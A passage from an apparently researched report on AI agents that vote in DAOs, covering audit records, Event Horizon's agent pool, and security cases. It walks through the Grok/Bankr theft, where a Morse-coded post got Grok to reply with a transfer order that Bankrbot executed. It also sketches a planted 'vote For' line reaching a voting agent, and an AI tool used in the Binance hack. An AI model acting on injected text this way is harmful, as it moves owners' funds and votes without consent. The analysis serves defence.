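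An operator can reduce this risk by publishing the cleaning code and freezing its output before any voting model reads it. The operator can do the same with the models' instructions. Karim's plan made Melchior responsible for security and decentralisation, but in the vote on Polkassembly, Melchior described its role as assessing growth and return on investment. The change may be innocent, but it shows that auditors need the exact instructions behind each vote, because they can't infer them from the model's name.

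Old votes also need permanent links. The Subsquare page for one test-network vote, *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, links to a manifest whose address includes the proposal's number but no vote number. *Cybergov V0* acknowledges that comments always link to the latest vote. After a revote, anyone who followed the link in an old comment would find files that don't match the hash recorded with the original vote.

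### Why a second run may give another answer

The obvious test of a published output is to send the same input to the same model again, but an honest answer can fail it. Models usually choose each token partly at random. At temperature zero they always choose the highest-scoring token, but the scores can vary slightly between runs because computers round numbers. In the standard 64-bit format, for example,

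(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

The two sums should be equal, but in the second the computer rounds away the 1. Different hardware, or a different mix of customers' requests processed together, can change the order in which a server adds numbers. If "Aye" and "Nay" have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can reverse the vote. The provider may also have retired the model or updated it under the same name.

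Repeating the request many times is more informative. If an auditor gets Nay in 97 of 100 runs but the record shows Aye, the vote deserves investigation. The mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because an agent that gives unusual answers 3% of the time would produce one in about every 33 votes without any interference.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a stronger test. The operator can publish a hash of the weights along with the software version, the settings and the random seed. An auditor with similar hardware can then rule out an unannounced model update and compare the answers token by token. Karim planned to use open models, so this kind of audit would have suited Cybergov.

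### Signed answers and proofs of inference

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, designed a system called sign-c that lets an agent detect a changed answer. A gateway at the provider signs each tool call, and a small program beside the agent checks the signature before anything acts on the call. The signature covers

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c is the part of the response that the agent will execute. The function κ puts messages into a standard form, so a router can change the spacing or the order of fields without invalidating the signature, but changing a vote from 0 to 1 would invalidate it. Including the session and turn prevents a router from reusing an old signed answer.

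A router could remove the signature, so the checking program has to be set up in advance to reject unsigned answers from this provider. It also has to get the provider's public key by a route the router doesn't control. The router can still withhold a response, but the operator would notice that.

In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and no others, and added 0.0167% to response time. However, it signs only structured tool calls, not ordinary prose, so it would not protect the ENS tutorial agent until the developer made the vote a tool call. An optional encryption layer protects the rest of the message, including the proposal's text.

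The extra computation is therefore a minor obstacle. The major one is that only the provider can add its signature, and Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered one. Signed answers would also improve public records like Cybergov's, because anyone could check a published signature. An agent with a direct connection has good evidence that an answer came from the provider, but it can't pass that evidence on to outsiders.

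A sealed router needs less cooperation. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the message-handling part of a router inside an enclave, which the agent checks before sending any text. This added about six milliseconds per request and required no change by the provider. Phala's *attested routing* describes a commercial gateway that issues signed receipts containing hashes of the request and response.

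A signature shows what the provider sent, but the provider could still sign the output of a cheaper model. A cryptographic proof of inference would rule that out. The provider first publishes a hash of the model's weights, w. With each answer y to an input x, it supplies a proof that

y = M(w, x, r)

where M is the model's calculation and r is any randomness used. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation, and some types of proof keep the weights secret. It would establish which weights produced the output from that input, but it wouldn't show that the input was the real proposal or that the vote was wise.

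Such proofs take far more computing than producing the answer, because the provider has to turn the model's arithmetic into a form that others can check. An operator can't avoid this extra computing by testing from outside, because the checks that Wu and colleagues ran through ordinary APIs cannot authenticate a model. Wu and colleagues also describe methods that need less computing, such as one that checks a model's internal values against a secret test, but the provider has to take part in these too.

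## Event Horizon: one operator running and signing for every agent

Cybergov combined three models into one voter. Event Horizon, a service that votes in DAOs for small token holders, gives each user a separate agent, so its results show ballots from hundreds of accounts. But it runs all the agents on the same model and signs for all of them. For a few months in 2025, it directed 7 million votes in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum.

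### From a user's preferences to the pool's vote

A new user claims a free voter pass. As Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* explain, the service then creates a wallet for the agent, not the user, and gives that wallet one vote. According to Event Horizon's *Agentic governance*, the user answers questions about risk and governance style and can choose among three main archetypes. The software stores these preferences as text, along with anything the user later asks the agent to remember.

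When a DAO opens a proposal, the system works as follows:

1. The software copies the proposal to Event Horizon's own space on Snapshot and adds the text to a database that every agent can search.
2. It runs the model once for each agent. Each prompt begins with that agent's personality and memories, followed by the proposal and material such as the forum debate. The model can also look up news, older proposals and web pages.
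3. The model chooses For, Against or Abstain and gives its reasons.
4. Event Horizon signs a Snapshot ballot with the private key of the agent's wallet.
5. The copied vote closes 24 hours before the original. Event Horizon counts the ballots, checks the winning choice against the payload it is about to submit, and casts the whole pool's vote for that choice.

In the last step, "payload" seems to mean the encoded vote, not the contract calls that the proposal would execute. The check should therefore catch a For vote that the software has encoded as Against, but not a proposal whose code does something its description leaves out.

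The agents differ only in their personalities and memories. They share the model's weights, the tools, the database and the voting software. Users can preview a vote and override it by telling the agent how to vote, so even a manual vote depends on Event Horizon's software and signature.

### Where the operator could change the result

| Step | What the operator could do | What an outsider could notice |
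|---|---|---|
| Copying the proposal | Alter the text, or leave a proposal out | A difference between two public pages |
| Admitting agents | Create agents with nobody behind them, or freeze real ones | The number of accounts, but not who is behind them |
| Building the prompt | Edit preferences, or choose which news and posts the model receives | Nothing directly |
| Running the model | Switch models, or repeat a run until the answer suits | Perhaps a sudden change in voting patterns |
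| Signing | Sign a choice that the model didn't make | The ballot, but not the model's answer |
| Closing the copied vote | Add ballots in the last minutes | A late rush of ballots |
| Casting the pool's vote | Vote against the winning choice, or not vote | A mismatch between two public results |

No evidence has emerged that Event Horizon misused these powers. But outsiders can fully check only the copying of the proposal and the casting of the pool's vote, because the inputs and outputs of those steps are public. For the steps in between, they have only the ballots and summaries of the agents' reasons that Event Horizon produces. The specification describes no public record of model runs like the one Cybergov publishes. A user can compare a ballot with the earlier preview, but Event Horizon produces the preview too.

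The operator could have changed the outcome without interfering with the agents. The DAO's votes went to a single pool wallet that Event Horizon ran, and no contract forced that wallet to follow the agents' ballots. Someone who stole the wallet's key could also have cast all 7 million votes, and the hundreds of separate agent wallets gave no protection against that.

The thief couldn't have taken the tokens, though. Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool* assigned custody of them to the Multisig Support Service (MSS), which operates shared accounts for the Arbitrum DAO. The MSS could make the pool abstain, and it could withdraw the delegation if members requested it in a Snapshot vote.

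Event Horizon later promised to let the MSS veto a result for up to 22 hours after the copied vote closed. That left about two hours before the original vote ended. Because a Governor contract rejects second votes, the pool had to wait for the veto period to end before voting on-chain.

The rules in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation* show that Arbitrum, like ENS, counts Abstain votes towards its quorum, so even a forced abstention could help a proposal pass.

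### How a pool for people became a pool of agents

Before Event Horizon introduced AI voters, the team argued in *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) that someone with $500 of ARB, Arbitrum's token, had no good reason to vote because the vote would change nothing. The team asked the DAO to delegate 7 million ARB for a year to a pool that any holder of a voter pass could help direct. The whole pool would follow the majority of those who took part, so each person's influence would be greatest when few others voted. The DAO agreed in September 2024 and also paid the team 200,000 ARB.

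By December, Event Horizon (2024) had issued 610 voter passes, but only about 18 people voted on each proposal. The team had started to consider AI agents and suggested that 500 of them might represent the community better than 20 people voting by hand.

Early in 2025, the pool suffered a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Only about 30 accounts had voted, so a few fake ones could have a large effect. Event Horizon responded by moving all voting to agents that it could freeze. It also announced that it would track users' IP addresses, block services that hide them, and read users' conversations with their agents for signs of duplicate accounts. The team accepted that this was more centralised but argued that using the pool's votes was a privilege nobody had paid for.

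This made fraud harder for outsiders but gave the operator more control over who could vote. It also quickly raised the number of ballots. In a mid-term report, Event Horizon counted more than 150 agents, each directing about 43,000 ARB.

The team argued for agents on the grounds that a lack of voting power was only half the problem. To vote well, people also had to read long forum debates, attend calls and often vote on the same proposal twice, and most had no time for this. An agent could do that work using the user's answers to a two-minute questionnaire. Event Horizon preferred 10,000 agents voting with 90% accuracy to 10 people voting by hand, because it cared most about whether users' wishes were reflected in the vote.

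A delegate replying in *Event Horizon Updates* instead concluded from the same low turnout that most people weren't interested in voting, even when they could influence 7 million votes. Event Horizon had predicted more than 2,600 voters but attracted about 16 per proposal, some of whom were already delegates. In the delegate's view, replacing uninterested people with agents would raise the number of ballots without giving anyone the "meaningful say" that the DAO had paid for.

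### The vote to cut the delegation

In May 2025, L2BEAT, a research group that is also an Arbitrum delegate, asked the DAO whether it approved of the change. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave members the choice of keeping the delegation at 7 million ARB, reducing it to 100,000 or ending it. With 100,000 ARB, the experiment could continue without deciding any proposals. L2BEAT thought the move to agents was a good idea but pointed out that nobody had voted for it.

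Several delegates wanted to end the delegation. Curia argued that a treasury-funded project should ask for approval before changing its purpose. FranklinDAO said that keeping any delegation would reward the team for departing from its mandate, and proposed giving the votes to active delegates, up to 500,000 each.

Others supported the smaller delegation because they doubted the turnout figures. SEEDGov compared the 187 active agents with the 18 or so people who had voted in December and asked who controlled the agents. Event Horizon could point to its fraud checks, but outsiders could not repeat them.

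The main argument for keeping all 7 million votes was about the quorum. JoJo, a delegate replying to L2BEAT, was sceptical of AI voters but feared losing a block that always voted. The DAO was about to vote on lowering its quorum for constitutional changes from 5% to 4.5%, and JoJo estimated that removing the pool would cancel at least a quarter of the benefit. Other delegates wanted a compromise of 500,000 or 1 million votes. JoJo's concern was reasonable, but delegating the tokens to someone other than Event Horizon could also have addressed it.

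Event Horizon backed L2BEAT's proposal, describing it as a transitional step. Its agents cast 189 votes for cutting the delegation to 100,000, 25 for keeping it and 3 for ending it, with 1 abstention. The DAO chose the same option in June. According to an update in the proposal's forum thread, the votes represented more than 3% of the eligible supply, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury.

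The pool kept growing after the number of ballots cast in it fell sharply. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* recorded 385 ballots in a council election that closed in December 2025. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] [Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation*, a copied vote that ended in March 2026, received two, both Against. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins from the Treasury* (2026), another copied vote in April, received none.

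Neither page gives a reason. It is more likely that Event Horizon had stopped running most of the agents than that users had lost interest, since the agents were supposed to vote without their users. Users couldn't simply run the agents elsewhere, because Event Horizon controlled the software and the keys. Under the pool's rule, two ballots in March would have decided how to use whatever votes the pool still had.

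### How many independent voters the agents amount to

Event Horizon expected a larger number of agents to make the pool safer. More agents do help against Sybil attacks, because an attacker needs more false accounts to outvote 187 agents than to outvote 18 people, but they don't protect against errors that the agents share. A misleading post in the common database can reach every agent, and an attacker can plant one without any accounts.

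The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Give each agent an error of 1 if it votes differently from how its user would have voted, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are n agents, each agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the agents' errors were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ n. The number of independent agents that would give the same variance as the real ones is therefore

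effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The following table uses 610, the number of voter passes in December 2024, as a hypothetical number of agents. The values of r are also assumed.

| Assumed r | Effective number, 610 agents | Effective number, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 610 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 86 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The effective number of agents can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many agents there are. At r = 0.5 that limit is 2, and recruiting another 9,390 agents would barely raise the effective number.

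This weakens Event Horizon's case for 10,000 agents with 90% accuracy. Suppose every user opposes a proposal, and each agent has a 10% chance of voting For by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the pool will practically never vote For. But suppose that on half of such proposals all the agents make the same choice, which is wrong 10% of the time, and on the other half they err independently. Each agent is still 90% accurate and r is 0.5, but the pool now votes against its users' unanimous wishes on 5% of these proposals, even with 10,000 agents.

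The real value of r could be much lower than 0.5. The agents voted almost unanimously at Scroll, another Ethereum-based network, where Event Horizon reported majorities of 160 out of 161 and 127 out of 130. This agreement doesn't show that their errors were strongly correlated, because accurate agents would also have voted this way if nearly all the users supported the proposals. Before Event Horizon introduced agents, 55 of 59 voters had supported an earlier Scroll proposal.

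The agents could also disagree. Event Horizon reported that they voted 79 to 17 in favour of one Arbitrum grant programme, and that many of the opponents preferred quick gains in the token's value. Their stored preferences evidently had some effect. Still, Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* called the lack of differentiation between agents one of the greatest limits of agentic governance, and said that prompts alone produced only subtle differences. It proposed further training to make the agents' reasoning more distinct.

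Debate between agents doesn't solve this problem. When about 93% of the agents supported the lower quorum, Event Horizon staged a debate between one representative of each side. The two representatives agreed to recommend the cut, with stricter conditions for future cuts. A debate can bring out a neglected objection, but if both sides run on the same model, they may share a false belief that neither will challenge.

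### How winner-take-all enlarges a small shift

The pool's voting rule makes shared errors more damaging. Suppose 300 of 610 agents favour a proposal and 310 oppose it, so the pool casts 7 million votes Against. A misleading news article then persuades six agents, about 1% of the total, to switch sides. The count becomes 306 to 304, and the pool casts 7 million votes For. This changes the margin in the DAO by 14 million votes. If the pool had divided its votes in proportion to the agents' ballots, the margin would have changed by about 138,000, roughly a hundredth as much.

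The winner-take-all rule also hides disagreement among the agents. In October 2025, they voted 229 For and 123 Against on a proposal about council members' pay, with 32 abstaining. With the reduced delegation of 100,000 votes, the rule would cast all 100,000 For, while a proportional split would cast about 59,600 For, 32,000 Against and 8,300 Abstain. In the December election, the leading candidate had only 39.5% of the agents' votes, so the rule would have counted most agents' votes for a candidate they hadn't chosen.

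One argument for voting as a block is that small token holders have little influence individually, and a pool that splits its votes evenly cancels itself out. Event Horizon nevertheless proposed splitting its votes, using a tool from the software company ScopeLift, so that results would better reflect users' preferences.

Splitting the votes would reduce the harm from a few wrong ballots in a close vote. It would help much less if nearly all the agents made the same mistake, because the split votes would then be almost as one-sided as a block vote. Some delegates wanted the DAO to divide its delegation among several competing AI providers instead. Different software, data and operators would limit the harm from one company's failure, although the providers' agents could still make the same errors if they used the same model.

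### Whether an agent votes as its user would

Event Horizon judged an agent by how closely its votes matched those its user would have cast by hand. This is a sensible standard, but the 90% and 95% accuracy figures in the team's arguments were illustrations, not test results. The team planned to ask users about past votes and to treat continued use as a sign that they were satisfied.

Continued use is weak evidence that an agent votes as its user would want. The service is meant for people who don't want to follow governance, so many of them won't notice a vote they would have opposed, and an agent that misrepresents them can go on voting for months.

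*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on how well a model votes, although it tested a different task. The researchers ran one agent on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, Aave and Uniswap, and compared its choices with the DAOs' decisions. Four tools supplied the proposal and its voting history, the tone of the forum debate, how votes had accumulated, and market data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then chose the option it judged best for the DAO's long-term growth. It had no user's preferences to follow.

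The agent matched the final decision on 92.5% of proposals. Human voters who had taken part at least five times matched it 76.6% of the time on average. Capponi and colleagues also measured agreement by voting power and by headcount:

token agreement = voting power that chose the agent's option ÷ all voting power used

headcount agreement = voters who chose the agent's option ÷ all voters

Token agreement and headcount agreement can differ widely. If one holder with 900 tokens votes For and nine holders with 10 tokens each vote Against, an agent that chooses For agrees with 91% of the tokens but only 10% of the holders. Across all the proposals, both measures averaged about 91%.

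Most of the proposals were easy to predict. On average, the winning option had 94% of the voting power, and on half of the proposals it had about 99% or more. The breakdown by type shows how much this matters:

| Proposals | Number | Humans matched the result | Agent matched the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, calling for a protocol change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two-sided, not calling for one | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
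| Several options, calling for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, not calling for one | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting the human figures by the number of proposals gives about 88%, which reduces the agent's lead from 16 percentage points to about 4. Human voters are also a weak baseline, because some vote Against on principle and aren't trying to predict the winner. Comparing the agent with a rule that always votes For would better test whether the agent had learned anything beyond the fact that most proposals pass.

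On 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power, the agent matched the result 54.2% of the time. It agreed with 66.8% of individual voters but with only 45.3% of the voting power, so its votes matched those of small holders more often than those of large ones.

### Whether the agent already knew the results

The agent could see votes that people had already cast, which might explain its success. Capponi and colleagues therefore reran it without the current discussion or vote counts. It still matched 91.7% of the results, so it didn't depend much on the counts.

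That test couldn't remove what the model had learned in training. GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, and several of the eight DAOs had been publishing their votes for years by then, so the training data may include the results of some proposals, or forum posts that mentioned them. Capponi and colleagues list the limits of their data and their use of a single model among the study's weaknesses, but not this possibility. Reporting the score separately for proposals made after October 2023 would show how much this affects the result.

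The market data raises a similar concern because it covered the time from three days before each vote to three days after. If the agent received the later figures for the proposal it was judging, it had information from after the result.

Capponi and colleagues also examined whether the agent's choices were good for the DAOs. In most categories, token prices rose after about half of the decisions the agent endorsed and about half of those the DAOs adopted. The researchers interpret this as a sign of economically sound voting. But the agent and the DAOs made the same choice more than 90% of the time, so price changes after the two sets of decisions were bound to be similar.

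### Matching the majority is a different task

Matching every past DAO decision wouldn't show that an agent could represent a particular person. Suppose 70 of 100 users want to vote For and 30 want to vote Against, and the DAO passes the proposal. If all 100 agents vote For, every agent matches the DAO's decision, but 30 of them have voted against their users' wishes. The published count would be 100 to 0, with no sign that anybody had objected.

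A model trained or tested on past majorities will tend to get votes wrong for users who disagree with the majority, and these users most need a personal agent. Users who usually agree with the majority lose little by having an agent that predicts it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed personal voting models that would follow each user's preferences instead.

Event Horizon could have measured this by asking a random sample of users to vote on contested proposals before they saw their agents' choices. The sample would need to include people who rarely logged in, since their agents had the least supervision. Comparing the two sets of votes would show how often the agents were right, and whether they did better than giving every user the majority's view. It would also show whether the agents erred on the same proposals, providing an estimate of r to replace the assumed value.

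## The Grok and Bankr thefts: when text counts as authorization

Event Horizon ran every step from the model to the signature, whereas a theft on 4 May 2026 involved two AI systems from different companies. The thief used them to empty a wallet without breaking into either system or stealing a private key. One was Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to posts on X. The other was Bankr, a service that trades and sends cryptocurrency on plain-language orders, which people can give by posting to its X account, Bankrbot.

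### How a public reply moved three billion tokens

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one. The wallet was on Base, a network built on Ethereum, and held a token called DRB, short for DebtReliefBot. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* reconstructs the theft in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet came to hold a Bankr Club Membership, an NFT that reportedly widened what the wallet could do through Bankr.
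2. The attacker posted a coded message on X, reportedly in Morse code.
3. Grok replied with a translation. It was an order, addressed to Bankrbot, to send DRB to the attacker.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner, and 3 billion DRB left the wallet.

The attacker's post has since disappeared, so the Morse code is known only from other people's written accounts. The transfer is on Base's public record.

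The attacker quickly sold the tokens, which CryptoSlate valued at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives two figures for the loss, roughly $150,000 and about $174,000. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest, worth $30,000 to $40,000 at those prices. Some reports described the missing 20% as an informal reward for finding a bug. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called it theft and said the attacker offered the 80% only after members had obtained the attacker's personal details.

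Each component did roughly what its developers had built it to do:

| Component | What it was entitled to do | What its design took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Bankr's membership check | Unlock features for a wallet that holds the NFT | The wallet's owner wanted the NFT |
| Grok | Post replies under its own name | A translation is only a translation |
| Bankrbot | Turn orders on X into transactions from the author's wallet | An order from Grok's account came from the wallet's owner |
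| Signer | Sign the transactions Bankr requested | Bankr had checked that the owner wanted them |
| Base | Carry out transactions with valid signatures | A valid signature meant consent |

### Who controlled Grok's wallet

Bankr says that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet, and that Bankr neither has custody of the wallet nor holds its keys. 0xDeployer added that nobody at xAI administered this wallet. Yet BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. These statements can both be true if a separate wallet service holds the key and signs at Bankr's request. But key custody also covers who can cause a key to sign, and Bankr could do so on 4 May.

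Bankr's rule works for a person's account, because a stranger would need the password to post from it. Grok's account replies to strangers, and what they write shapes its replies. Anyone on X therefore had some control over what the account posted and, under Bankr's rule, over the money.

The sources disagree about whether the attacker sent the membership NFT. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found it already in the wallet, while BeInCrypto writes that the attacker sent it as a gift from an address called ilhamrafli.base.eth. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* also describes a gift and cites an X user, Jeremybtc, on its purpose. Anyone could settle the question by checking Base's records, which show who sent the NFT.

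The wallet's powers are less certain. John says the wallet had limited ability to make transfers by default, and BeInCrypto says the NFT activated its full set of powers. CryptoSlate agrees that the NFT expanded the wallet's privileges but doesn't treat that as the whole explanation. If the attacker sent the NFT as a gift, they raised the wallet's permissions without anyone's consent, since an ordinary blockchain account can't refuse a token. A service should give a wallet new powers only when the wallet's owner asks for them.

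Token holders can also delegate votes to an agent without its operator's agreement. An operator who judged an agent safe with 500 votes may later find that it has 150,000, so the operator should set a level of voting power at which the agent stops voting until someone has reviewed it.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this kind of failure a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it to act for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records gave the name of the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output,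 and the compiler overwrote the file.

On 4 May, a stranger chose the recipient of a transfer that Bankrbot had permission to make, just as the user chose the file that the compiler had permission to write to. Grok was a second deputy, because the stranger needed an order under Grok's name and got Grok to write it.

A notation from the theory of access control shows what Bankr's check left out. A system may carry out a statement s if some party A makes the statement and A has authority over it:

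(A says s) and (A controls s) ⟹ s

Let A be Grok's account and s the order to send the tokens. Bankr could verify that the post came from A, and its own rule gave A control of the wallet, so the order seemed to follow. But Grok was translating somebody else's message. If B is the attacker, the accurate description is

A says (B says s)

This authorizes the transfer only if B controls s, and B had no right to the tokens. Bankr's software dropped the inner "B says". A stricter account check wouldn't have helped, because the post really did come from Grok. Bankr needed to check whether anyone entitled to the tokens wanted to send them.

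CryptoSlate suggests that Grok could screen its replies for text that looks like a command. That might have stopped this theft, but xAI can't know every bot that reads Grok's posts or what each one treats as a command. The AI Incident Database records the theft as incident 1556 and names both Bankr and xAI among the alleged developers of the systems involved. The case against Bankr is stronger because only Bankr had decided that a post could move money.

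### What a signed request would add

The order that Bankrbot obeyed already named an action and a recipient. It contained nothing that only the wallet's owner could have supplied. A safer service would require a structured request and a signature on it:

m = (account, action, recipient, limit, expiry, nonce)

σ = Sign(k, H(m))

Here k is a private key that the owner uses to approve requests, H is the hash function and the nonce is a number that works only once. The service acts if the signature matches the owner's key, the request hasn't expired, the nonce is new and the transaction stays within the stated terms. An instruction to a voting agent can have the same form:

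| Field | For a transfer | For a vote | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Send DRB on Base | Call `castVote` on one Governor | Using the approval for something else |
| Recipient | One address | One proposal's identifier | Redirecting it |
| Limit | A maximum amount | One choice from one account | Enlarging it |
| Expiry | Ten minutes from now | The close of voting | Using it after circumstances change |
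| Nonce | 41 | 42 | Using it twice |

A Governor's proposal identifier includes a hash of the payload, so an approval that names the identifier also fixes the code that would run. The nonce matters more on Snapshot than on a Governor, which rejects a second ballot anyway. Suppose an operator tells the agent to vote For on Snapshot and later changes the instruction to Against. Without the nonce, someone who resends the first instruction could make the agent sign a new For ballot with a later timestamp, which would replace the vote Against.

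The signature protects the owner only if a model can't obtain it by writing text. If a program had automatically signed every order in Grok's replies, the attacker would have received a properly signed request with all six fields filled in. The approval key has to belong to a person, or to software that applies the person's rules without following the model's instructions.

Grok's wallet had a more basic problem because, by 0xDeployer's account, there was no person to approve its transfers. A confirmation message from Bankr to Grok on X wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could have prompted Grok to agree. A wallet should be able to receive tokens but not send them until someone has claimed it and registered an approval key.

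### Bankr's repairs and the later breach

An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore replies from Grok, so that nobody could use one language model to inject instructions into another. The developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. They would have caught the omission with an automatic test that sent each new version an order from Grok's account and stopped the release if the agent obeyed.

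Bankr has now added a stronger block on Grok. It also told owners they can restrict which internet addresses can use an API key, limit what each key may do, and switch off orders from X replies. The first two controls wouldn't have helped on 4 May, because the order didn't come through an API key. The third would have helped only if somebody had been looking after Grok's wallet and had switched those orders off. The block on Grok also doesn't cover other chatbots that post on X and later acquire a wallet. Turning off orders from replies by default for every account would protect those chatbots' wallets as well as unattended ones like Grok's.

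CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation also describes lists of approved recipients. Such a list would have stopped the transfer no matter how convincing the order looked, as long as nobody could add a recipient by posting on X.

Bankr had a second incident that month, which press reports on 19 May sometimes discussed alongside the first. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, an attacker gained access to 14 wallets, and Bankr paused transactions and promised to repay the users in full. Bankr was still investigating, so the breach can't be counted as another case of one AI system acting on another's instructions. Bankr advised the affected users to generate new seed phrases, the lists of words from which wallets derive their keys. That is sensible when keys may have leaked, but it would not have protected Grok's wallet, because Bankrbot would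 have acted on the same post with a new key.

### When one voting agent reads another's comment

Another agent can use the reasons that Cybergov and Event Horizon publish as evidence, but it shouldn't treat them as voting instructions.

Suppose a research agent summarises ENS proposals on the forum, and a second agent with 150,000 delegated votes follows its recommendations. A grant applicant ends a long post with "Recommendation: vote For". The research agent quotes the line in its summary, and the voting agent mistakes the quotation for the research agent's own recommendation. As with Grok's translation, the words are attributed to the agent that repeated them instead of the person who wrote them.

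The same thing can happen inside a single agent. In human.tech's ENS tutorial, Claude summarizes the proposal before stating its own choice. If the summary quoted a "VOTE:" line from the proposal, the program would sign the proposer's choice even if Claude recommended the opposite.

The separate fields for instructions and outside data that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested would help, as long as software fills them according to where the text came from. If the research agent can choose the field, a planted sentence may lead it to put the applicant's recommendation among the instructions. Giving the research agent a signing key wouldn't solve this, because it could sign the planted recommendation. Its messages should count as evidence whether or not they are signed.

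Some operators will still want their agent to follow a delegate they trust. The agent can copy that delegate's recorded ballot, which names a proposal and a choice and carries the delegate's signature. The operator's settings should name the delegate and the DAO, so that the authority to copy comes from the operator and a comment can't extend it. Copying fails when Snapshot keeps ballots private until voting closes, as in ENS's steward election. The agent also repeats the delegate's mistakes. If the agent adds nothing, token holders could delegate directly to the trusted voter.

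### The AI tool inside Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its own AI tools to get closer to its wallets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) set out the main steps from Binance's own preliminary report:

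- **June:** An engineer who was setting up an AI coding assistant installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for managing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
- **September:** A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a company that didn't exist and downloaded its coding test, which contained malware.
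- **20 October:** From that engineer's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to reach the systems of two wallet developers. Along the way they found a credential that allowed them to deploy containers, the packages in which Binance runs its software.
- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to deploy a container with a malicious script, which reached the service that signs transactions for Binance's wallets.

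The AI tool therefore helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others. Neither Radar Digital nor The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports what permissions the tool had, or whether the attackers gave it instructions in words or just used its connections. The tool was a confused deputy if it could open systems that the second engineer couldn't, because the attackers then gained authority they had not yet stolen. If it had only that engineer's permissions, they could in principle have done the same things without it, perhaps more slowly. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool, which suggests that it found something to correct but doesn't show what.

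In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. Segal lists the rest as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software, and says "None of it required a model". The reported steps support this. They also suggest that the deployment permission did more damage than the AI tool, since it let the attackers move from a developer's computer to the signing service.

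The signing service then repeated Bankr's mistake on a far larger scale. It accepted requests from a script because the script ran inside Binance, much as Bankr accepted an order because it came from Grok's account. Binance splits signing among several parts, so there was no single private key to steal, but the attackers didn't need one while the service would sign for them.

Stopping withdrawals didn't stop the theft. The attackers had used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account give a contract some of its powers, to authorize transfers outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a procedure for cancelling these authorizations, and the last unauthorized transfer went through almost four hours after the first. The operator of a voting agent faces the same risk if the policy check refuses token transfers but allows the key to sign such an authorization. The authorization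 would stay in force after the agent was switched off, so the operator needs a tested way to revoke it.

Operators should also check what their own AI tools can access. A coding assistant running under the same user account as the ENS tutorial's agent could read WaaP's saved login, and anyone who hijacked the assistant could then request signatures without sending the voting agent any text.

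## Shade Agents: keys controlled through secure hardware and a contract

In most of the cases so far, the operator could make the agent's account sign a vote that the model had not chosen. Shade Agents, a framework for the NEAR blockchain, was designed to prevent this. IQ.wiki's *Shade Agents* dates the framework to 20 February 2025. The agent's program runs in a secure hardware enclave, a smart contract decides which programs may request signatures, and a network of parties that each hold a share of the key produces the signatures.

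NEAR now tells developers not to use the framework, which has had no maintenance since 19 April 2026. The code is still public, but teams that run it have to maintain it themselves.

### From attestation to signature

The contract must check which program is requesting a signature. When an enclave starts a program, the hardware records hashes of what it loads. The hardware can then produce an attestation, which is a statement of these hashes with a signature that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. NEAR's *Terminology* calls the hashes measurements and lists six. Five cover the enclave's setup, virtual hardware, kernel, system image and key provider, and the sixth covers the application.

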